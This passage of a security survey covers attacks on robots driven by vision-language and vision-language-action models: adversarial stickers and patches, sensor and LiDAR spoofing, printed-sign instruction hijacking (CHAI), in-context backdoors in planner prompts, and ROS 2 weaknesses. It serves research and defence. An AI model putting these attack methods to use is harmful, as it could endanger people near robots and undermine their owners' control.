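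CHAI works because the robot reads a sign and follows it, while TRAP uses a pattern that disrupts the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues give the two attacks different entry points. The coarser scheme of Gong and colleagues loses this distinction, placing both in the foundation model layer, under "visual manipulation", with planning as the target. Only the access column separates them, with "None" for CHAI and white-box for TRAP.

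TRAP and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* both corrupt the chain of reasoning that some VLAs write out before acting. TRAP does so from outside, through a patch that the camera sees, while the other attack changes the reasoning directly and leaves the image and the instruction alone. Gong and colleagues nevertheless assign TRAP to the model and the more direct attack to the surrounding robot. They argue that the reasoning text is part of the pipeline from instruction to action. This is defensible, but it applies to TRAP as well.

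The in-context backdoor is hard to classify under either scheme. Some robot planners receive a few worked examples in their prompt, each pairing an instruction with the code that carries it out. The attacker poisons some of those examples without changing the model's parameters, and the planner then writes faulty programs when certain words or objects appear.

Liu and colleagues discuss this attack under context and memory, but in their list of studies they also label it a supply-chain attack, which they define as acting before deployment. Gong and colleagues call it model compromise, alongside attacks that do change the parameters, and say it happens at deployment. Their supporting ecosystem layer includes memory modules, so the attack could have a third location if the robot fetches its examples from an outside store. The choice matters in practice. An engineer who took "model compromise"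 literally might scan the weights and find nothing, because the poison is in the examples.

The surveys disagree about where backdoors in general belong. Both cover 11 studies that Liu and colleagues label as supply-chain attacks, but Gong and colleagues put eight of them in the foundation model layer and three in the supporting ecosystem. The three are a backdoored add-on for a language model that controls robots through ROS 2, the booby-trapped security package, and TrojanRobot. In principle, the two categories differ in whether the attacker corrupts the model or the route by which it reaches the robot, but a company that downloads a backdoored model has both problems.

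The surveys differ on middleware in the same way. Liu and colleagues treat the robot's internal messages and its links to outside services as one attack surface. Gong and colleagues assign flaws in ROS 2's access control to the embodied system, but interception between a robot and its cloud service to the supporting ecosystem. In both cases Gong and colleagues split a category that Liu and colleagues keep whole, while for CHAI and TRAP it is Liu and colleagues who make the split. Converting one survey's results into the other's therefore requires going back to the underlying papers.

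This comparison doesn't measure how consistently people would apply either taxonomy, because the surveys used different rules. Measuring that would require several people to code the same papers independently with the same instructions. Gong and colleagues had at least two authors independently review ambiguous cases and settle them by discussion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that coding several surfaces per study involves judgement. Neither survey reports how often its coders agreed.

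### Robots without a separate plan

Liu and colleagues say that the boundaries between reasoning, planning and action become implicit when a VLA has no explicit plan, but that analysts can still treat the input, the internal representation and the power to act as separate.

Their own labels support this only partly. VLAs account for 25 of their 58 attack records, and 22 of those 25 list the action interface as an attack surface. Only one lists planning: *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, whose VLA writes out its reasoning. Of the 33 records about other systems, 16 list planning. In practice, the planning category is almost never used when planning happens inside the model.

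Replacing a robot's separate planner with a single vision-language-action (VLA) network leaves many entry points unchanged but alters how an attack propagates. In both designs, a sticker enters through perception and a forged message enters through middleware. With a separate planner, an engineer can trace a misread sign from the camera to a wrong plan and then to a wrong turn, and can place a check between the plan and the turn. With a VLA, the record may contain only an image and a movement.

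The internal-reasoning surface is the hardest category to keep precise. Every successful attack on a VLA's inputs changes its internal activations, so someone classifying attacks loosely could apply this label to all of them. Liu and colleagues reserve it as an entry point for attacks that target the reasoning directly, and warn that it could otherwise become an unfalsifiable "catch-all". Applying their rule requires knowing what the attacker was optimising, which the robot's maker usually can't tell from logs after an accident.

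The four-layer scheme is less affected by changes in architecture than the component labels are, because it makes fewer distinctions. Planning inside a VLA still belongs to the foundation model layer. With the component labels, Gong and colleagues describe a VLA as covering both planning and policy, but list BadVLA's target as the policy and TRAP's as the planner.

Liu and colleagues suggest designing VLAs to output information that an outside monitor can check, such as their uncertainty, a safety cost or the reason for an action. This would restore a boundary between reasoning and action. But attackers could corrupt these new outputs, as TRAP corrupts written reasoning, so the monitor would need evidence from outside the model.

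### Where the research is concentrated

Liu and colleagues count how many of their 58 attack records and 61 defence records involve each surface:

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action interface | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
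| Physical semantic environment | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, network and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| World state and localisation | 4 | 8 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to far more than 58 and 61 because most studies involve several surfaces. Only five attack records list just one. The published list doesn't mark which surface is the entry point, so the 29 records for the action interface can't be counted as 29 attacks that enter there. In 28 of them, the attack also involves a surface earlier in the taxonomy, such as perception or user instructions. The other is a study of attackers who intercept network messages.

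The perception figure also needs care, because eight of its 29 records also involve the physical semantic environment, including CHAI, where the robot reads the sign correctly. Counting only the earliest surface listed for each study changes the ranking, putting the supply chain first with 16, followed by perception with 14, user instructions with 13 and the action interface with at most one. This method is rough, since the earliest surface listed isn't always the entry point, but it suggests that attacks involving the action interface mostly start elsewhere and pass through it.

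That makes it a natural place to put a defence, and 46 of the 61 defence records involve it. A check there can stop a dangerous command whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues point out that such a check may not detect a poisoned memory or a forged map. If someone moved the kerb on the delivery robot's map by a metre, a monitor that uses the same map would approve a path into the road. Liu and colleagues also point out that relying on the check too heavily can make a robot stop when nothing is wrong.

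Middleware has the lowest ratio of defences to attacks, with two defence records and six attack records. Both numbers are small partly because of the survey's scope. Liu and colleagues studied robots that use foundation models and deliberately left out conventional robot security except where it covered infrastructure that these robots also depend on. That exception added five attack records and three defence records to the survey. Engineers may know much more about protecting robot networks than this table suggests.

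As Liu and colleagues warn, these counts reflect academic attention, not the probability of an attack. This is partly because VLAs are popular and researchers can build tests that compare images or movements more easily than realistic tests of long-term memory or a whole fleet. Gong and colleagues found a similar imbalance, but this is not independent confirmation, because Liu and colleagues used that survey as one of their main starting points for collecting papers.

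## Attacks through sensors and the physical scene

The sticker on a sign, the false LiDAR return and the printed instruction work in physically different ways and require different things of the attacker. A purely digital test would treat them alike, because all three reach the model as changed numbers.

### Objects that mislead a model

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published the field's best-known physical attack, in which black and white stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had concluded physical attacks were no threat, because altered images often lost their effect after minor transformations.

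A sign's appearance in the image changes as the camera moves. If a square sticker 10 cm wide appears 6 pixels wide from 10 metres away, it covers 36 pixels. From 2 metres it appears 30 pixels wide and covers 900, so fine detail that fools the network at close range is lost at 10 metres. A view from the side squashes the pattern, low sun changes its colours, and the printer may not have reproduced those colours accurately.

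Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the attacker's optimisation problem. Their method, expectation over transformations (EOT), looks for an altered object $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right].$$

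Here $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $t$ is one way the camera might see the object, drawn at random from a range $T$ of distances, angles and lighting. The first term rewards patterns that produce the wrong answer across that range. The second penalises visible differences from the original object $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Because EOT averages the logarithm of the probability, it favours stickers that work consistently across distances. Suppose one sticker produces the wrong answer with probability 0.99 at 5 metres and 0.05 at 10 metres, and another with probability 0.5 at both. The first has the higher average probability (0.52 against 0.5), but its average logarithm is lower ($-1.5$ against $-0.69$), so the second scores higher under EOT.

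Athalye and colleagues applied this to solid objects by treating the rendering of a 3D model as one of the transformations. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the attacker can calculate how changing those colours affects the classifier's error. They had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in full colour and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

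An attack that must work under more conditions needs a more visible change. In simulation, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for solid objects than for flat images. A sticker that works throughout a robot's approach is therefore unlikely to be invisible, but, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, it rarely needs to be.

Athalye and colleagues assumed full access to the classifier's gradients. An attacker without that access would need a surrogate model, a printer and a few minutes alone with the sign. The attacker is hard to catch in the act because they don't have to be there when the robot arrives. But the sticker remains as evidence, and the robot's maker can compare the camera's images with a map of expected signs.

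### Patches, phantom arms and spotlights

Since 2024, researchers have tested similar attacks on VLAs, mostly in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four groups of tasks are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the Long tasks require several steps in a row. The usual attack puts a printed pattern, called a patch, in the camera's view. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), an early study, found that patches did more damage when the attacker knew more about the model.

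*VLAGuard* (2026) tests random patches as well as optimised ones, a comparison that many attack papers lack. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, failed an average of 23.2% of tasks with no patch and 49.5% with a random one. It failed every task in all four groups with either of two optimised patches. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 3.2% of tasks with no patch and 19.7% with a random one. A study that compared only the clean scene and the optimised patch would overstate the effect of optimisation, because any brightly coloured sheet of paper might cause some of the failures. The random-patch results also show what a vandal could achieve without any knowledge of the model.

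The same attack can affect some models much more than others. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) optimised patches on the Spatial tasks alone and tested them on all four groups of tasks. Under one such attack, VLA-Hijack, the model OpenVLA succeeded in at most 7% of tasks in any group, while the model π0 succeeded in 8–40%. A "phantom robot" attack, which adds a second robotic arm to the scene, reduced OpenVLA's success to 1–7% and π0's to 25–61%.

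The paper's defence against the phantom arm checks whether the camera's view is consistent with readings from sensors in the robot's joints, which measure the arm's position without the camera (engineers call this proprioception). A printed pattern can change the camera image but not the angle of an elbow, so the attacker would have to corrupt a second, unrelated source of information. This defence helps less with the delivery robot's sign classifier, because wheel encoders provide no information about a sign's content.

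*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) shows that an attacker may not need to print anything, since a simple spotlight was enough to make a vision-language-action (VLA) model fail in simulation. Training the model on images with varied lighting seemed to fix the problem, but real-world experiments showed that the model had only learned to ignore colour. A robot trained this way might resist the spotlight but be unable to fetch a red parcel when asked. Tests of defences against physical attacks therefore need to include tasks that depend on information the defence may have taught the model to ignore.

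### Signals that corrupt the sensor

A sticker leaves the camera working properly. In a transduction attack, the attacker uses sound, light or radio waves to make the sensor itself produce a false reading. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe a sensor as a chain of components. A transducer turns a physical quantity into a voltage, amplifiers and filters clean up the voltage, and a converter turns it into numbers. Each component $i$ has a transfer function $f_i$, which describes how its output depends on its input $x_i$ and on ordinary noise $n_i$:

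$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i).$$

An attacker adds deliberate noise $a_i$ at one or more stages, and the sensor's final output becomes

$$\hat{y} = F(x_1, A), \qquad A = [a_1, \ldots, a_m],$$

where $F$ is the whole chain and $x_1$ is the genuine physical signal. The attacker controls $A$, and only by emitting physical signals. They can't open the robot or alter its data after digitisation, but they can buy a similar sensor and study it.

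Yan and colleagues describe the result as a "chain of blind trust", since each component treats its input as valid. An amplifier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its output includes a small unintended term proportional to the square of its input, and an attacker plays two tones at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, both too high for people to hear. Squaring their sum produces

$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos(2\pi(f_1 - f_2)t) + \cos(2\pi(f_1 + f_2)t).$$

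The difference $f_1 - f_2$ can fall within the range of speech. A filter after the amplifier removes the high frequencies, as designed, and leaves a sound that nobody in the room heard. The same filter placed before the amplifier would have removed both tones before they could produce that sound. Yan and colleagues note that, in general, an attack depends on every step in its chain, so a designer may stop it by blocking one step.

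Motion sensors are vulnerable to sound for a different reason. A gyroscope contains a vibrating part, and strong sound near that part's natural frequency produces seemingly random readings, which can stop a drone from flying properly. Yan and colleagues classify this as denial of service, because the sensor no longer gives usable measurements. Spoofing instead makes the sensor give false but plausible measurements. In their example, sound makes a motionless phone report movement, and a toy car steered by tilting that phone drives off.

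Spoofing is harder because the attacker usually can't see the sensor's output. *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* (2022) explains that the attacker's signal has to travel to the robot and pass through its circuits, which change it in ways the attacker can't fully predict. An attacker who only wants the robot to stop doesn't need to control the sensor's output that precisely.

The model excludes attacks that change the thing being measured. If someone warms a thermometer with a hairdryer, the thermometer still accurately measures the air around it. The model excludes stickers and printed instructions for the same reason. This boundary is sharper than the one "perception" gives. A better-designed sensor may stop a transduction attack, but it will still photograph a sticker accurately.

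Cryptography alone can't prevent sensor attacks. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) points out that the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one fundamentally cannot be authenticated. Even if the delivery robot signed every LiDAR message, the distances in those messages could be false.

### Fake obstacles and missing ones

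A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo returns after a delay $\Delta t$, the object is at a distance of $c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can send a false echo. To make an obstacle appear at a chosen distance, they have to time the echo precisely, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the obstacle by 1.5 metres.

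Early work concentrated on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could reliably add at most 200 false points to the sensor's scans, a limit set by the attacker's hardware. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) criticised the field for drawing general conclusions from that one sensor and for assuming attacker abilities that nobody had demonstrated. They measured attacks on nine LiDARs, old and new, and on three types of object detector.

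Some of the newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, so a false echo arrives at the wrong moment or lacks the pattern. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, these features were effective against fake objects, but attacks that hid real objects worked on both newer and older LiDARs.

To make a LiDAR detect a pedestrian who isn't there, an attacker must place false points in the right positions, whereas hiding a real pedestrian only requires corrupting the true points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a jamming attack that fires pulses far more often than the LiDAR does. Nearly every genuine pulse then picks up several false echoes, and the scan becomes close to random noise. Software that receives only the finished scan can recover almost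 nothing from it, so the paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of light reaching the detector, before it is processed into a scan.

Hiding a real object from the delivery robot is arguably worse than adding a false one. A false obstacle makes the robot stop, but a hidden cyclist may be invisible to the only sensor that measures distance directly at night. A defence against fake points protects mainly against false obstacles.

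False echoes can also damage the robot's map. Robots often work out where they are by matching each new scan to earlier ones, and this matching had been hard to disrupt on streets with many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) disrupted it even in cities and indoors by changing the shape and timing of the false points. The paper's defence compares the result with readings from the robot's inertial sensors. A scan is suspect if the map shows a sideways jump that those sensors did not detect.

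The attacker needs a suitable laser, electronics to time it and a clear line of sight to the sensor. *WIP* (2024), a study of vehicles at cruising speed, reports that aiming at a moving LiDAR from the roadside is a significant difficulty. The delivery robot is easier to aim at. An attacker 10 metres away has to turn the laser by about 17 degrees per second as the robot passes at its top speed of 3 metres per second, compared with about 80 for a car at 50 km/h.

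*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) notes that a laser, a specially shaped object and an ordinary object in the right place can all produce the same false points in a lidar scan. The scan alone may not reveal which one the attacker used, but only the laser attack involves a false measurement. Defenses based on pulse patterns would therefore not stop an attacker who uses a real object, such as a cardboard box.

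### Lasers, radio waves and ultrasound against robot arms

Most earlier research on sensor attacks tested sensors on their own. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how these attacks affect a vision-language-action model (VLA) that depends on the sensors. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, ran them against four models in LIBERO, and then attacked a real robot arm equipped with two cameras and a microphone.

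The camera attacks work at different stages between the scene and the computer. A strong laser overwhelms the light-sensitive chip. A projector adds a false picture to the scene, and a flickering laser leaves coloured stripes because the chip records an image row by row. Radio interference corrupts the colours or joins parts of different frames as the image travels from the chip to the computer. Ultrasound shakes the motion sensor that the camera uses to steady its picture, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image.

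On the real arm, which had to pick up a block and put it down, each model had 10 attempts under each condition:

| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour stripes from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Joined frames from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
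| Colour stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoken instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False spoken instruction added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Across the six camera attacks, the arm completed the task in 12 of 240 attempts, compared with 33 of 40 without an attack. In some failures it dropped objects, hit things or picked up the wrong item.

The table only partly supports Lu and colleagues' description of the simulated and real results as strongly aligned. In the simulator, π0 still completed between 77% and 98% of tasks under the strongest projected image, but on the real arm it completed only one in ten. The task and the fine-tuning data differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simulator seems to have made π0 look much safer than it was.

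The microphone results show that a robot can resist a false voice instruction because it depends little on spoken instructions, a weakness that also makes it hard to command. The false instruction told the robot to ignore its orders and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT, which has an extra component to help it follow instructions, obeyed and failed its task every time. Yet it completed 7 of 10 attempts with no usable instruction, presumably because the scene left little doubt about what to do. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two π0 models may have memorised which actions go with which scenes, which would make them less dependent on instructions.

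Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the type of sensor. This makes the attack look easier than it is, because ultrasound blurs the image only if the camera has motion-based stabilisation, and a laser produces stripes only if the camera records row by row. An attacker would have to find this out or bring several kinds of equipment. Yan and colleagues more realistically assume that the attacker can study a similar sensor beforehand. In both cases, the attacker must be within range while the robot is working, but can switch the signal off afterwards and leave nothing behind.

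As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models with simulated attacks in 30% of the data. Against medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success on the Object tasks rose from 0% to 66.6%, but on the Long tasks it reached only 8%. Against joined frames, it rose from 0.6% to 3.4% on the Object tasks. The retraining used the same six attacks as the test, so the results give little evidence about other attacks. Training can help a model cope with a poor image, but it can't recover information that never reached the computer. To deal with that loss, the robot needs shielding around the camera's cable, a second camera that the same beam can't reach, or a rule that stops the arm when the picture makes no sense.

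### Signs that a robot reads and believes

A printed instruction exploits a robot's ability to read text and follow instructions, which designers want it to have. In 2024, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues drew instructions onto images and got GPT-4V to abandon its task in 15.8% of cases (*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*). The attack worked only on models that were good at both reading text and following instructions.

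Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, turned this into an attack on robots and vehicles. They started from the observation that simply holding up a sign often fails. A driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign saying "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. They therefore search for the wording $v$ and the appearance $\theta$ together:

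$$\max_{v,\,\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(p, g(I_i; v, \theta)) = y_i^*\right].$$

Here $f$ is the model that controls the robot, $p$ is its standing instructions, and $g$ pastes the sign into camera image $I_i$. The sum counts the images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i^*$. As in EOT, the attacker optimises over many views because they don't know exactly what the camera will see. A sign designed for a single view of the landing task worked 84% of the time on that view but only 48% on new ones. Designing the sign for many views raised its success rate on new ones to about 71%.

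The search starts with a language model, which proposes short phrases, then others based on which ones succeed, until it has a list of up to ten. An optimiser then tries combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on those that score well.

Burbano and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5, on three tasks. In one, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In another, DriveLM, a driving system, had to choose its next action in street scenes, some with pedestrians crossing. In the third, CloudTrack, a drone's tracking system, had to find a particular police car. These are the success rates on images that played no part in designing the signs, beside the rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer anyway:

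| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The sign increased the share of InternVL's driving decisions that favoured the attacker by only 18 percentage points, because the model often made the wrong choice even without it, as the "no sign" columns show. The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but its detailed results give 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models on the images used in the design.

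The researchers then printed the signs and tried them on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These are rates of wrong commands, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned that the car could hit something, cited the sign's text, "PROCEED ONWARD", and ended with the conclusion that it was safe to go. In a flight simulator, where each decision affected what the drone saw next, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

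Both models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently. It is hard to predict whether they would be more or less vulnerable, since better reading makes the attack easier but better judgement helps the robot resist it.

Gong and colleagues list CHAI's access requirement as "None", but Burbano and colleagues' attacker queries the target model in advance and knows the standing instructions it receives. Once the design is ready, the attacker needs only a printer or a screen and a place in the camera's view. The preparation made a large difference on some tasks. With GPT-4o, the landing attack succeeded 25.5% of the time with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% of the time when the attacker optimised the colours too. For CloudTrack, the attack already succeeded 86.5% of the time with plain colours.

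Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional patch on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image worked 10% of the time. One covering 64% worked 40% of the time, but few attackers could cover that much of a camera's view. The researchers used a different model, LLaVA, for these tests, so the results don't prove that words work better than patterns.

A rule that only authorised people may give orders would block "leave all parcels here". It wouldn't necessarily block "Safe to land", which is a false claim about the roof, not an order. In the CloudTrack attack, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car made the system identify it as the police car. A robot that treats scene text only as information can still be misled by it, so it also has to check the text against other evidence, such as whether people are standing on the roof.

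Removing text from the robot's view would prevent these attacks but create new dangers. Roadworkers, for example, direct traffic with handwritten signs, and the robot can't know all of them in advance. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission. This requirement is right, but they did not build or test a system that meets it.

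### Which attacks fit a bounded perturbation

A norm-bounded test can include a sticker by limiting the number of altered pixels, but the same sticker covers 36 pixels at one distance and 900 at another. The limit therefore has to apply to the area of the sign that the sticker covers, with expectation over transformation (EOT) handling the changes of view. A spotlight may alter every pixel it reaches, but the test can include it by limiting the lamp's brightness and colour.

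A threat model can also limit the number of false LiDAR points an attacker adds, for example to 200, a figure that came from measurements of real equipment. Jamming has no useful limit of this kind because it can replace nearly the whole scan.

For attacks on cameras, the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. Lu and colleagues simulate the blinding laser by blending the original image $I$ with a recorded laser pattern $L$:

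$$I' = (1 - \alpha) I + \alpha L.$$

At their weakest setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, a black pixel under a white part of the pattern changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the earlier example's limit of 0.03, yet OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial tasks was 85.0%, compared with 84.7% without an attack. A test with that limit would exclude this harmless change along with the dangerous ones. Joined frames fit the limit even less well because they move whole sections of the picture.

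CHAI's printed sign fits the mathematical definition of a norm-bounded attack because it changes a limited region of the image. But the norm-bounded test scores the model's answer against the original image's label, and a sign can legitimately change the correct answer. A real "road closed" notice should change the robot's route, and a forged one may be identical to it pixel for pixel. The difference is who put the notice there, which cannot be captured by limiting the size of the change.

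Some attacks work without tampering with any image. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes AARONS, which exploits a navigating robot's reliance on landmarks staying in place. If someone moves a distinctive bench to the next corner, the camera still records the real scene, so there is no corrupted image to compare with a clean one.

| Attack | Can a bound on the input describe it? |
|---|---|
| Sticker or patch | Yes, as an area on the object, over a range of views |
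| Spotlight | Yes, as limits on the lamp |
| Added LiDAR points | Yes, as a number of points |
| Blinding laser | Only with a bound too large to be informative |
| LiDAR jamming, joined frames | No useful bound |
| Printed instruction or false label | The pixels, but not what makes the attack work |
| Moved landmark | No |

Biggio and Roli's more general threat model can accommodate all of these because its set of permitted changes, $\Phi(x)$, doesn't have to be a limit on pixels. For a sensor attack, it can be the set of outputs $F(x_1, A)$ that an attacker can produce with a given laser, at a given distance, for as long as the robot stays in view. Someone has to measure that set with real equipment, and the measurement goes out of date when the equipment improves. For example, the 200-point limit on the VLP-16 reflected what one team's hardware could do in 2020.

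## Attacks on the software, networks and hardware around the model

The delivery robot can misbehave even if its sensors work, its training photographs are genuine and its model gives the right answer. The planner may correctly choose to go straight while a forged message or a tampered chip turns the wheels. Attackers can interfere with the middleware, the firmware and updates, the compilers and libraries that turn a model into a program, and the memory and processors that run it.

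The NIST taxonomy leaves most of these attacks to traditional cybersecurity. Treating them as ordinary security problems with known remedies is largely right for forged steering commands, but less so when the compromised component stores a learned model or supplies it with data.

### Robots on the open internet

The designers of ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, deliberately left out security because they had no clear idea of the threats and were not security experts. A central program called the master tracks which programs publish and subscribe to each topic, and it trusts anything that connects to it. If the master is reachable from the public internet, anyone can read the robot's sensors or move its motors.

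In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues searched all of the roughly 3.7 billion public internet addresses for such systems. Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 of them, more than 70% at universities and research institutions. Between 12 and 19 per scan appeared to be real robots, and most of the others were simulators, idle installations or sensors without motors. Two of the robots belonged to the researchers, who had not meant to put them online.

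The counts are approximate because DeMarinis and colleagues read only the names of topics, to avoid moving a stranger's robot. With permission from a research group at another US university, they read one robot's camera feed and moved the robot remotely. A second team ran two internet-wide scans with a tool described in *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018).

These scans are now old, and they provide little evidence about commercial robots behind a company firewall. They do support the "known remedies" reply, since a network administrator can block outside access to the master with one firewall rule. The researchers thought most sites should do this instead of setting up complicated authentication.

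### Weaknesses in Secure ROS 2

ROS 2 has no central master and sends messages through a standard called DDS. DDS has optional security features, which developers can use through a set of tools called Secure ROS 2, or SROS2. Each program gets a certificate that proves its identity and a signed permission file that lists the topics it may use. SROS2 also encrypts messages, which ROS 2 otherwise sends as plain text. With these features on, the malicious program that crashed the TurtleBot3 could not have published "turn right" unless its permission file allowed it to use the velocity topic.

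Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, asked what an attacker could still do if the owner had configured everything correctly but one robot in the fleet was malicious. They formally described how ROS 2 programs communicate and found four weaknesses using a model checker, a tool that searches for sequences of events that break stated rules.

Two of the four weaknesses let a robot keep permissions that its owner has withdrawn. The old permission file's signature remains valid after the owner issues a new file, so a malicious robot can save a copy of the old one and load that instead. It can also keep its old permissions by not restarting a program, because ROS 2 applies new permissions only when a program starts. The other two weaknesses leak information. By default, the middleware signed some messages without encrypting them, exposing which programs were communicating.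 The permission files in official example projects also contained more information about other robots than each robot needed.

In a simulated airport, a malicious cleaning robot collected permissions from every zone it had worked in, until it could close automatic doors in front of other robots. On a simulated campus, it published false GPS positions for another robot. The central controller planned that robot's route from the wrong starting point, and the robot followed it into an obstacle.

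Deng and colleagues repeated the false-position attack on three physical TurtleBot3 robots. With obstacle avoidance off, the victim hit walls and other robots. With it on, the robot stopped working because avoiding obstacles conflicted with its commands. Neither failure required a model error, since the controller planned a reasonable route based on the false position.

An owner would struggle to find the culprit, because the messages did not identify their publisher and SROS2 kept no logs. Even with encryption, an eavesdropper could infer who was subscribed to a topic, because ROS 2 sent the same message separately to each recipient, producing packets of similar length at almost the same moment.

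The maintainers of ROS 2 acknowledged the findings. At the time of the paper, owners had to revoke certificates by hand. According to the researchers' project page, *secure sros2*, the maintainers added certificate revocation to the development version in July 2022. Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* describes revocation lists, which block certificates that an owner has withdrawn before they expire. Deng and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully patch the two permission weaknesses, because an owner can't constantly check every robot over an unreliable network. They proposed encrypting each message so that only currently authorised robots can read it.

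The unencrypted default was a setting in Fast DDS, one of several implementations of the standard. Its developer, eProsima, announced in *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS* that Fast DDS would remain the default implementation in the ROS 2 release of May 2026. The encryption setting may have changed, but an owner should check it.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that numerous ROS 2 systems have only part of their security configured, although their developers believe they are using it. One likely reason is that the security features are hard to use. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools for securing ROS 2 and gives usability as a reason for building them. But a project that began later that year at the Southwest Research Institute in the United States still found much of the ROS 2 tooling "difficult and unintuitive" with security switched on.

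The security features also depend on the software underneath them. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out that DDS security assumes a sound operating system and does not keep checking that its own files are intact. They exploited this by spying on the encryption library and by altering the file that specifies where DDS finds its secrets. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes a tampered version of the SROS2 package that steals credentials as the owner creates them. The attacker can then impersonate one of the robot's programs and pass the certificate check.

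### Firmware and updates

Firmware is software stored on a device to operate its chips. The delivery robot's firmware regulates the motors and runs the safety timer. An attacker who replaced it could swap left and right or remove the timer. The main computer's logs would show only correct commands, so an investigator who trusted them might blame the motors.

Researchers have reported weak security in commercial robots for years. DeMarinis and colleagues cite 2017 work by Cerrudo and Apa, who found home and research robots with such poor authentication that an attacker could control them or install new firmware. The same paper cites a survey of experts on industrial robots, in which 30% had robots accessible from the internet and 76% had never carried out a professional security assessment.

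Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, reviewed 89 studies and identified firmware tampering and insecure middleware among the risks to humanoid robots. One study they discuss found 114 security issues across 15 robotic platforms. They also scored three commercial humanoids, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, by matching 35 kinds of defence against 39 kinds of attack. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

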